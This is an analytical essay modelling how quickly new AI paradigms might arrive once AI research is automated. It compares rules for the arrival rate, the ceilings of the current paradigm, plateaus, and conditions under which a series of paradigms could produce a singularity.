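Davidson's later report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023), avoids the problem by assuming that companies reach AGI by improving and scaling up current machine learning methods, without a new algorithmic paradigm. It also assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better software only reduces that amount.

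The framework therefore measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows about 3.2 times per year, a simple calculation that ignores any help from AI gives eight years. In the full model, AI automates more and more of the research and the wider economy, and the best-guess inputs give about five years. A simulation that varies all the inputs gives a median of about three years.

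This framework could represent a new paradigm as a sudden gain in software. If the paradigm made training a hundred times as efficient, it would cover two of the four factors of ten at once and save four years in the simple calculation. The framework cannot represent a paradigm that provides an ability current methods could not reach at any scale. It also has no ceiling at which researchers would have to wait for a new paradigm.

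Davidson widened the results by hand because the model left out both some kinds of sudden progress and the delays in training and deploying systems. The median stayed at three years, while the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20. These adjustments are guesses, but a breakthrough with an uncertain date would similarly make both very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely, without necessarily changing the median.

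### New paradigms as ordinary software

The research organisation Forethought has published two models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of computer hardware. One of these, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, counts new paradigms as part of software. Its definition of software ranges from the general idea of deep learning (training very deep neural networks on large amounts of data) to better prompts and minor efficiency tweaks. All of these contribute to one measure of progress with one value of r.

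The evidence on the value of r comes mainly from Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (where a system learns from rewards) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust up for improvements in capabilities and down for the lack of new hardware, and arrive at an r of roughly 0.5 to 2.

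The image recognition data run from 2012 to 2022. Deep learning took over the field at the start of that period, and transformers, first designed for language, began to compete with older network designs near the end. The r of 1.4 therefore includes some progress from new paradigms, but the data cannot show whether twice as many researchers would have brought transformers to image recognition any sooner.

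Even a single technique can produce a large gain. Forethought cites an analysis of enhancements made to language models after their main training run, such as fine-tuning on examples or tool use. In a particular domain, a single enhancement often improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a roughly hundredfold increase would. With steps this large, a smooth curve that fits a decade of progress well may still be a poor guide to the months after automation.

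Eth and Davidson also suggest that new paradigms could help AI research get around bottlenecks. With fixed hardware, automated researchers might run out of compute for experiments. The field might then move to a paradigm that needs fewer experiments, perhaps one in which AI systems design their successors explicitly instead of training them. Similarly, they argue, if the months it takes to train a large model became the bottleneck, there would be large incentives to find methods that avoid training.

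An incentive raises the share of researchers who search for a new paradigm, w, but does not directly affect each searcher's chance of finding one, a. Fusion researchers, for example, have had strong incentives without quick success. Eth and Davidson reasonably claim only that a shift to a new paradigm is possible. To expect an explosion despite a compute bottleneck because of this possibility, a reader must also assume that a suitable paradigm exists and that automated researchers would find it within months.

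A successor might also improve more slowly than deep learning has. Eth and Davidson use a survey of algorithms across computer science to get a rough idea of how fast a very different kind of AI might progress. On problems with very large datasets, close to half of the families of algorithms hardly became more efficient over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

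The current paradigm's ceiling could matter soon even without an explosion. In one of the paper's scenarios, r is 0.7, so progress slows. The first doubling takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If the ceiling were fifty times the starting level, AI systems would reach it in a little over a year. Further progress would then have to wait for a new paradigm, just as it would after an explosion.

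### The limits of all software

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds a ceiling on software progress. The simulation starts when AI systems can replace each human researcher at a company with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but compute for experiments stays fixed, so Davidson and Houlden put the initial speed-up in software progress at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Their median starting value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

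They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten will. For four months instead of a year, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the combined progress from software and hardware in a recent year, so three years of it requires six years' worth of software progress.

The authors think that thirty years of progress in one year would require either repeating a tenfold efficiency gain thirty times or a major paradigm shift, and that the paradigm shift is more likely. The simulation could not have produced thirty years of progress, however fast the AI systems worked, because it assumes a ceiling between 6 and 16 years of progress away. Its result is best read as a statement about how much room there is for improvement.

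The authors estimate that room by first comparing AI with people. They assume that the first fully automated researchers will take about 10^28 operations to train, while a human learns over a lifetime with about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty, matching human learning would be a gain of two to six factors of ten. Better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten. The total is a ceiling on all software that anyone could write, including under undiscovered paradigms. The ceiling of the current paradigm could be much lower.

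We can use the medians to estimate the effect of a lower ceiling. Suppose the current paradigm runs out after ten more doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold. With the paper's assumption that software has recently doubled every three months, and an initial speed-up of 8, the simulated AI systems reach that limit in a little over three months. Those ten doublings amount to only 1.25 years' worth of overall progress. Without the lower ceiling, the systems would make more than four years' worth by the end of the year, so almost three quarters of the year's progress depends on a new paradigm arriving promptly. The chance that one arrives in the remaining nine months is 7% if h is 0.1 per year and 89% if h is 3.

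The authors acknowledge that their model, because it assumes smooth trends, leaves out both a radical paradigm shift and the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after automation. They write that it therefore underestimates the chances of very large and very small explosions. Their value of r also depends on how much past progress came from paradigms that would have arrived anyway. If that share was a sixth, an r of 1.2 drops to 1.0, and the initial acceleration disappears.

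### A yearly chance of a steeper trend

The forecasts that have moved so much in 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has a different structure, with three stages. AI systems first automate coding, then research taste, which is the ability to choose good directions and experiments, and finally improve themselves without needing human researchers. For the first stage, the model extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

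With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, research taste alone does not produce an explosion in the median case, because each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Growing compute and better coding also help, and the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder. Lifland raised this to 30% after considering what the model leaves out, partly because companies with abundant AI labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute.

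Kokotajlo directly discusses two abilities that current AI systems may lack and that might take a paradigm shift to achieve: learning continually from experience and learning from small amounts of data. He doubts that AI systems need either ability to automate AI research, and expects such paradigm shifts to follow soon after research accelerates dramatically. This amounts to a high effort elasticity, θ.

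In the same discussion, Kokotajlo wonders whether to model new paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of METR's trend. Suppose task length doubles every six months, and a new paradigm would cut this to three months. Over five years, the old trend gives ten doublings. A shift at the end of the second year would raise that to sixteen, making the final tasks 64 times as long as under the old trend. With a 10% chance of a shift each year, there is a 59% chance that none occurs in the five years.

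The project prefers a curve that bends steadily upwards, which gives every simulation some acceleration, whereas a yearly chance of a shift gives some simulations a great deal and most of them none. A yearly chance also has the same weakness as Davidson's calendar-year trials. A fixed percentage may be reasonable before automation, but it would contradict what Kokotajlo himself expects afterwards, so the percentage would have to rise with research effort.

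Kokotajlo also suspects that a later takeoff would be faster, because companies would have accumulated far more compute by then. This could be especially true if the delay came from waiting for a new paradigm, since companies could try it at full scale as soon as it arrived.

The 2026 updates mainly concern the first stage. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the length of coding tasks a weak basis for forecasts, partly because nobody knows which length corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also use AI companies' revenue. The engineers' speed-up is closer to the input the model needs. But it measures how much AI helps with today's research, most of which presumably improves existing methods. A company could double its engineers' speed without getting closer to a new paradigm.

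### Several sectors and growth spurts

The 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek uses a Jones-type equation for progress in each research sector, and progress in one sector aids research in others. New paradigms are again part of the average, but the model's structure shows how a ceiling on progress in one sector affects the rest.

For example, suppose that a 1% rise in the level of software technology raises the rate of new software discoveries by 0.7% and of new hardware discoveries by 0.4%, and that a 1% rise in hardware technology raises hardware discoveries by 0.7% and software discoveries by 0.4%. Each field's effect on itself is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth. But when both technologies rise by 1% together, discoveries in each field rise by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue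 of the table of effects exceeds 1. If software then reaches the ceiling of its paradigm, only hardware can still improve, and the acceleration ends because hardware's effect on itself is only 0.7.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. They stress that acceleration may not last, because the elasticities may fall as AI improves, and they call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

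One cause is that AI may be good at improving only some of the algorithms that a system needs. Suppose overall efficiency, A, depends on two parts whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI systems can improve A₂ but not A₁. If both start at 1, overall efficiency A is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in A₂ raises A to 0.91, and no further improvement in A₂ can raise it above 1. At the start, a 1% gain in A₂ adds 0.5% to A. After the tenfold improvement, it adds only 0.09%. The growth spurt therefore ends unless AI systems also begin to improve A₁.

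The other cause is a low ceiling. For example, kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, might already run at half of the chip's capacity. In that case, automated researchers can at most double the kernels' efficiency, however quickly they work.

Growth spurts are a version of state-dependent progress, in which a paradigm supports rapid gains until its easily improved parts run out. Cunningham and colleagues have no rule for when the next spurt begins. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making existing models run faster, and least where it takes many, as with designing a new architecture. If so, the effort spent on finding new paradigms would rise much less than total research effort, at least at first. They also mention that AI systems could get around this limit if they happened to discover a much more general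 learning method while pursuing a narrow goal.

Fixed compute could hold back a new paradigm even after it arrives. The paper discusses evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms have mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of algorithms, A. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 3,000 adds nothing until compute increases.

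The authors also roughly estimate whether progress is now accelerating by itself, by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They put it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5. Progress accelerates only if the product exceeds 1, so the second quantity has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

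The actual return seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Since then, Anthropic staff have reported becoming four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the return to be rising. METR's later estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled is consistent with a rising return, although it doesn't measure the return per point.

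The threshold is as uncertain as the return. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. In the same formula, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough for acceleration. But faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If a quarter of the growth in efficiency came from past paradigms that would have arrived without the extra research, the return to research is 0.75 and the threshold rises from 15% to about 20%.

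## One jump in research effort under each arrival rule

We can compare the arrival rules with a single worked example. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how often new AI paradigms arrive or how much room for improvement the current one has left. The results show how much the rules differ and are not forecasts.

### The example

Before automation, the arrival rate h is 0.1 per year, so the mean wait for the next paradigm is ten years. The current paradigm has room for another 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. Human researchers make AI software three times as efficient each year, so they would reach the ceiling in

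ln 1,000 / ln 3 = 6.3 years

Threefold is a fairly cautious figure for the human pace. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives it from the falling cost of running AI models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a deliberately conservative estimate of how fast effective compute grows.

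Automation then multiplies research effort by thirty overnight, and effort stays at that level. Progress within the paradigm speeds up by the square root of thirty, or 5.48, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the Jones equation. Forethought gets the same speedup from a simple model in which researchers think thirty times as fast but have no more compute for experiments. Progress therefore reaches the paradigm's ceiling after 6.29/5.48 = 1.15 years, or about fourteen months.

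Holding research effort at thirty times its old level leaves out the feedback from better software to still more research. With that feedback, software would reach the ceiling sooner, and the next paradigm would also arrive sooner under every rule except the fixed rate.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) distinguishes the initial speed-up from any later acceleration, and both from the plateau at which progress stops. Here the initial speed-up is 5.5, there is no later acceleration, and the plateau begins after 1.15 years unless a new paradigm arrives first.

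### The wait under each rule

In each case, the median wait is the time at which H, the running total of h, reaches 0.693. The chance of an arrival before the ceiling is 1 − exp(−H), with H evaluated at 1.15 years.

Under the fixed-rate rule, automation leaves the arrival rate h at 0.1 per year and the median wait at 6.9 years. The cumulative hazard H is 0.115 by the time the ceiling is reached, so the chance of an arrival before then is 11%.

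With an effort elasticity θ of 0.5, the arrival rate h rises to 0.1 × 5.48 = 0.548 per year, and the median wait for a new paradigm falls to 1.3 years. The cumulative hazard H is 0.629 at the ceiling, so the chance that a new paradigm has arrived by then is 47%.

With θ = 1, the arrival rate h rises to 3 per year, and the median wait for a new paradigm is 0.23 years, or twelve weeks. The cumulative hazard H is 3.44 at the ceiling, so the chance that a new paradigm arrives by then is 97%.

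Under the record rule, h = S/K, so a starting rate of 0.1 means that K is worth ten years of research at the old pace. After the jump, researchers add thirty years' worth every year, so t years later

h = 30/(10 + 30t) = 3/(1 + 3t)

The chance that nothing has arrived is the old K divided by the new one, or 1/(1 + 3t). It falls to one half after 0.33 years and to 1/4.44 at the ceiling, so the chance of an arrival by then is 77%.

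Researchers may also change what they work on. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come mainly in response to the current approach hitting its ceiling, when people pursue new paradigms harder because scaling no longer helps enough. Suppose that 2% of effort goes to searching for a new paradigm before the ceiling and 50% afterwards, and that θ is 0.5 for search effort. Up to the ceiling, this is the same as the plain θ = 0.5 case, so the chance that a new paradigm arrives by then is again 47%. At the ceiling, search effort rises 25-fold and h rises fivefold, to 2.74. H then has to rise by only another 0.064 to reach the median, which takes nine days, so the median wait is about 1.2 years.

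| Rule | h just after the jump | Median wait (years) | One wait in ten is shorter than (years) | One wait in ten is longer than (years) | Chance of arrival before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 23 | 11% |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 4.2 | 47% |
| θ = 0.5, more searching at the ceiling | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Record draws | 3, then falling | 0.33 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 77% |
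| θ = 1 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 97% |

### Burst and plateau

Under a fixed arrival rate, the jump in research effort usually produces a burst of progress followed by a long plateau. Within fourteen months, the automated researchers make software 1,000 times as efficient, compared with 3.5 times for human researchers over the same period. Nine times out of ten, they then run out of improvements before a new paradigm appears. The chance of a new paradigm arriving doesn't depend on how long the current one has lasted, so the plateau lasts ten years on average. During that time, research effort is thirty times its old level but produces no further improvements.

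Human researchers would have reached the same ceiling after 6.3 years. There is a 53% chance that no new paradigm has arrived by then. In that case, automation has brought the gains five years early, which could matter a great deal to people living through them, but the field is no further ahead than it would have been without automation.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a milder version of this path. AI agents are like robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose $100 million of human research would find 63% of the remaining improvements to some algorithm. Agents can reach only 60% of the improvements, but they find those ten times as fast for the same money. After $26 million, the agents have found 93% of what they can reach, and the next dollar achieves more if spent on human research. People alone would have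 needed $81 million to find as many improvements.

Automation moves the field forward once, and from then on people find the same share of what is left per dollar as they did before the agents arrived. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, the jump equals between a week and a month of one professional's work on a well-studied problem. A second run of the same agent would not double it. Each more capable generation of agents finds improvements that the previous one could not, which causes another jump. If new generations come quickly, total progress may look smooth.

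The plateau in their model is gentler than the one in the fixed-rate example because people can still make the harder discoveries, while a paradigm at its ceiling has none left for anyone to make.

### A brief pause or none

With θ at 0.5, the next paradigm has a 47% chance of arriving in time with or without automation, because automation speeds up both the approach to the ceiling and the search for a successor by a factor of 5.5. If the ceiling comes first, the pause averages 1.8 years, compared with ten years for human researchers. If half of the research effort moves to the search once the ceiling is reached, the pause averages four and a half months.

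When θ is 1, progress usually doesn't pause, because a new paradigm arrives before the old one runs out of room to improve. The median arrival time is twelve weeks, by which point the old paradigm has improved only about fourfold out of a possible 1,000-fold. Progress would look nearly continuous, even though the method changes partway through.

However, twelve weeks is shorter than a large training run, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more. If researchers have to complete a three-month run before they can use a new paradigm, the chance that it is ready before the ceiling drops from 97% to 93% with θ at 1, and from 47% to 39% with θ at 0.5. The delay makes little difference to one arrival, but it would matter more for a long series of them, because Ord's generation time, the time it takes better AI to produce still better AI, limits how close together they can come.

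### A boost that fades

Under record draws, h starts at the same value as with θ = 1 but falls as K grows. After 9.7 years it is back at 0.1, although research effort is still thirty times as high as before the jump. If the search continues after each success, the expected number of breakthroughs is ln(1 + 3t), which is 1.4 in the first year and 3.4 in the first ten. Two fifths of the breakthroughs expected over the decade therefore come in the first year. With θ = 1, the expected number over ten years would be thirty.

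A hundredfold rise in K brings ln 100, or about 4.6, breakthroughs on average, however long the rise takes. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They calculate that under full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the automated workforce by the same factor within months or years. The record rule implies that seventy years' worth of breakthroughs could arrive in that time.

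For the boost to last, effort has to keep growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers. AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the conservative one and 25-fold in the aggressive one. If effort grew at those rates after the thirtyfold jump, h would settle at ln 5 = 1.6 or ln 25 = 3.2 instead of fading. Over ten years, there would be about 17 breakthroughs in the conservative scenario and 32 in the aggressive one, compared with only four if effort went back to growing at its old rate of 10% a year.

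Such growth rates cannot continue for long on a fixed stock of chips. The conservative scenario relies on more computing power as well as better software, and a paradigm that has reached its ceiling yields no more efficiency gains. A field stuck at that ceiling would therefore also tend to lose the growth in research effort that keeps h high.

The maturity rule of Schaefer and colleagues has the opposite timing, because research raises h only by adding to knowledge. When the field reaches the ceiling, it knows what human researchers would have known after 6.3 years, so h is as high as it would have been then. But h has spent less than a fifth as long at each level on the way up, so a new paradigm is less likely to arrive before the ceiling than it would have been without automation. If knowledge stops accumulating at the ceiling, h also stops rising, and further research doesn't shorten the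 wait for a new paradigm.

### How wide the outcomes are

Even someone who knew the right rule could not predict the wait closely. For any constant rate, the 90th-percentile wait is 22 times the 10th-percentile wait. With θ at 0.5, that range runs from ten weeks to over four years. Under the same conditions and research policy, a company might never notice the old paradigm's ceiling or might spend three years stuck at it.

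Waits vary even more under the record rule, because each additional year of research adds less the longer the search goes on without success. The median wait is about a quarter of the median for θ = 0.5. About 6% of searches are still going after five years under each rule, but waits longer than that are more common under the record rule. One wait in a hundred exceeds 33 years, compared with 8.4 years for θ = 0.5. By contrast, moving researchers into the search at the ceiling barely changes the median but more than halves the wait that one in ten exceeds, from 4.2 years to 1.8.

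A single case would therefore be limited evidence about which rule holds. Reaching the ceiling without a successor is about 28 times as likely under the fixed rate as under θ = 1, so observing it would be strong evidence against θ = 1. But it is only 1.7 times as likely under the fixed rate as under θ = 0.5.

Improvement within the paradigm speeds up by the same factor of 5.5 under every rule, so a company's efficiency charts could look identical for the fourteen months before the ceiling, whether a ten-year plateau or a short pause follows. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau. It also reports that new data on automation may not settle the matter, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. The arrival rule is one such assumption in this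 example.

### Changing the numbers

Suppose that human researchers would reach the ceiling in Y years, and that automation multiplies effort by J. The arrival rate becomes h₀ J^θ and the ceiling comes after Y/J^λ years. Multiplying the two gives the total of h up to the ceiling:

H = h₀ Y J^(θ−λ)

The size of the jump therefore matters only through the difference between θ and λ. If new paradigms respond to effort more strongly than ordinary improvements do, a bigger jump makes a plateau less likely. If they respond less strongly, it makes a plateau more likely. (For record draws, H is the logarithm of 1 + h₀ Y J^(1−λ).)

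The next table changes one number at a time and gives the chance that a new paradigm arrives before the ceiling.

| Change to the example | Ceiling reached after (years) | Fixed rate | θ = 0.5 | Record draws | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 11% | 47% | 77% | 97% |
| Effort rises 3-fold | 3.6 | 30% | 47% | 52% | 66% |
| Effort rises 300-fold | 0.36 | 4% | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| Room for a 10-fold gain | 0.38 | 4% | 19% | 53% | 68% |
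| Room for a millionfold gain | 2.3 | 21% | 72% | 87% | over 99% |
| Human pace of 6-fold a year | 0.70 | 7% | 32% | 68% | 88% |
| Progress speeds up 2.8-fold | 2.3 | 20% | 71% | 87% | over 99% |

For a large jump, the arrival rule matters most. With effort up thirtyfold, going from the fixed rate to θ = 1 raises the chance by 86 percentage points, while increasing the room from a tenfold to a millionfold gain never raises it by more than 53 points. The rule also changes the median wait by a factor of thirty, while the amount of room has no effect on the median unless researchers change what they work on at the ceiling. With a threefold jump, the rules give much closer results, and the room left in the old paradigm matters about as much as the rule. Doubling the starting rate h₀ has the same effect on these chances as raising the room from a 1,000-fold to a millionfold gain, since both double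 H.

A thirtyfold jump in research effort requires AI to do much of the research. In Tadepalli's model (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), people must do the tasks AI cannot, and those tasks limit how much total research can grow. With Tadepalli's value for how poorly one task substitutes for another, AI must be able to do at least 73% of research tasks before total research can rise thirtyfold, even with unlimited compute. A threefold rise requires at least 35%, and a 300-fold rise at least 89%.

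Some of the additional effort may also be unusable. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that only so many researchers can work at once without repeating each other or waiting for each other's results. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If a field can use only ten times its old effort, a thirtyfold jump has the same effect as a tenfold one, and the chance with θ at 1 falls from 97% to 86%. Trammell's argument also casts doubt on the most extreme results, such as the median wait of eight days after a 300-fold jump with θ at 1. Eight days leaves hardly any time for one experiment to build on another.

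It also matters whether the extra effort comes from faster researchers or from more of them. In Forethought's model, thirty times as many copies working at ordinary speed raise the pace of progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate each other's work. The last row of the table uses that figure for improvements within the paradigm and leaves each rule's arrival rate unchanged. The ceiling then takes twice as long to reach, which gives the next paradigm more time to arrive. But if duplication slows the search for a new paradigm just as much, θ is also 0.3 and the chance is back at 47%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for a similar penalty on parallel work, and adds compute for experiments as a second input that researchers may be unable to do without.

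Estimates of the human pace vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, or about ninefold for the models with the best algorithms at each date. Tadepalli finds that this number accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether automated research would cause an explosion. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

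If the paradigm has a ceiling, a faster pace uses up the available room sooner. The conditions that favour a rapid explosion therefore also make it more likely to reach the ceiling before a new paradigm arrives. With θ at 0.5, the chance that one arrives in time falls from 47% to 32% at sixfold a year.

The pace within a single paradigm may also be much slower than these estimates, which can include gains from past changes of paradigm. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead finds that switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers accounted for 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. If the same share of the threefold yearly pace came from a change of paradigm, improvements within one paradigm would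 be only 1.36-fold a year. Automated researchers would then need 4.1 years to reach the ceiling, and the chance that a new paradigm arrives first would be 34% with a fixed rate and 89% with θ at 0.5.

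## Whether the waits shrink over a series of paradigms

The worked example stopped at the first new paradigm. If that paradigm makes AI systems more efficient, the field has more research effort for finding the next one. The waits could then get shorter each time, and in principle infinitely many paradigms could arrive within a few years. If each paradigm is much harder to find than the last, the waits will get longer instead.

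### Steps that take time

Ord treats progress as a loop in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. Each trip round the loop takes some time, called the generation time. Let T₁ be the length of the first trip, T₂ the length of the second, and so on, and let Aₙ be capability after n trips. Growth has a singularity if capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord proves that this happens if and only if

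T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and Aₙ grows without limit

The proof has three cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If Aₙ never passes some level, no number of trips will take capability past that level. If the sum is finite and Aₙ eventually passes every level, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date and take capability past every level.

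The first condition requires the generation times to shrink fast enough. Suppose the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, so that the nth takes 1/n years. These times approach zero, but their total grows without limit, because the third and fourth trips together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. A hundred trips take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, starting from half a year, all the trips take one year in total.

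How much each trip adds to A matters far less than how quickly the trips get shorter. In one of Ord's examples, every trip multiplies A by 2^A, which would take it from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, but there is still no singularity if the nth trip takes 1/n years. In another, the nth trip adds only 1/n to A, but the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and A becomes infinite after about 101 years.

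Ord also discusses Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the series reaches a singularity after four years. But Ord points out that real chips have needed more and more labour for each doubling. If every doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, the series would take eight years. If it took twice as much work, every doubling would take two years and there would be no singularity.

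### Paradigms as steps

The loops Ord considers take anywhere from seconds, for AI systems that rewrite the software around a model, to decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines. Ord does not treat the wait for a new paradigm as a generation time, so what follows extends the theorem beyond Ord's paper.

Suppose that each new paradigm multiplies research effort by m and that the next paradigm is d times harder to find, so the same effort would give an arrival rate d times lower. The additional effort multiplies h by m^θ and the additional difficulty divides it by d. The mean wait is 1/h, so at each step it changes by the factor

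q = d / m^θ

If the first wait is w, the later ones are wq, wq² and so on. Their total is w/(1 − q) if q is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The total is therefore finite only if

m^θ > d

We can use 1.83 years for the first wait, the mean from the worked example with θ at 0.5. If each paradigm makes AI systems ten times as efficient and the stock of chips stays fixed, m is 10 and m^θ is 3.16. The table shows times in years for two values of d.

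| Paradigm | Mean wait, d = 2 | Mean arrival date, d = 2 | Mean wait, d = 4 | Mean arrival date, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.83 | 1.8 | 1.83 | 1.8 |
| 2nd | 1.15 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 3rd | 0.73 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 5th | 0.29 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 6th | 0.18 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 21 |
| 10th | 0.03 | 4.9 | 15 | 65 |

When d is 2, each wait is 37% shorter than the one before, and the infinite series of waits takes about five years in total. When d is 4, each wait is 26% longer than the one before.

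Near the threshold, small differences in d greatly change how long the series takes. It takes 8.7 years if d is 2.5 and 36 years if d is 3, but never ends if d is 3.2. Nobody has measured d for AI paradigms, and distinguishing 3 from 3.2 would require a very precise count of past breakthroughs.

If we write d as m^κ, the condition becomes θ/κ > 1. This has the same form as the requirement that r be above 1 for smooth progress, with θ in place of λ and κ in place of β. In the example, θ/κ is 1.66 when d is 2 and 0.83 when d is 4. A field can meet either condition without meeting the other.

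The calculation also assumes that a new paradigm delivers its tenfold gain at once. At the pace in the worked example, automated researchers would need 0.38 years to make the improvements the first new paradigm allows. If each tenfold increase in effort makes this work 3.16 times faster, the delays across all paradigms add up to about half a year. The delays would be longer if the improvements within each paradigm also became harder to make.

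### A fixed rate rules it out

Under a fixed arrival rate, θ is zero, so m^θ is 1 however large m is. If h stays at 0.1 per year, every wait averages ten years and the total is infinite. The total could be finite only if d were below 1, meaning that each paradigm made the next one easier to find regardless of research effort, but then the rate would not be fixed.

A high r within each paradigm cannot change this, provided every paradigm has a ceiling. By any given date, only a finite number of paradigms have arrived, and each has room for a finite gain. If r is above 1, researchers reach each ceiling sooner and then wait longer for the next paradigm. Even if they used up a 1,000-fold gain the moment each paradigm arrived, efficiency would grow 1,000-fold per decade on average, or about twofold a year. That is slower than the threefold a year that human researchers managed in the worked example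 while their paradigm lasted.

### Random waits

The calculation so far has used mean waits, but the actual waits are random. If the waits are independent and each has a constant arrival rate while it lasts, their total is finite with probability one if and only if the sum of their means is finite, a standard rule given in *Balls-in-bins models with asymmetric feedback and reflection* (Menshikov and Shcherbakov, 2022). This randomness can therefore change when a singularity occurs, but not whether it does.

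To see why the rule holds, let T be the total wait. If the mean waits have a finite sum, T has a finite mean, so it is finite with probability one. The mean of exp(−T) is the product of 1/(1 + mean wait) over all the waits. If the mean waits add up to infinity, this product is zero, which is possible only if T is infinite with probability one.

The variance of the total is the sum of the squared mean waits. With d at 2, the total has a mean of 5.0 years and a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The first wait accounts for 60% of the variance, so much of the uncertainty about when such a series would end comes from not knowing when the first paradigm would arrive.

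The record rule has infinite mean waits, so it needs separate treatment. Under that rule, K typically grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) between one breakthrough and the next. If every breakthrough multiplies effort by ten, the typical wait falls to 27% of the one before. The total wait is then finite with probability one, as it is for any m above e, even though all the paradigms come from the same pool and keep getting harder to find.

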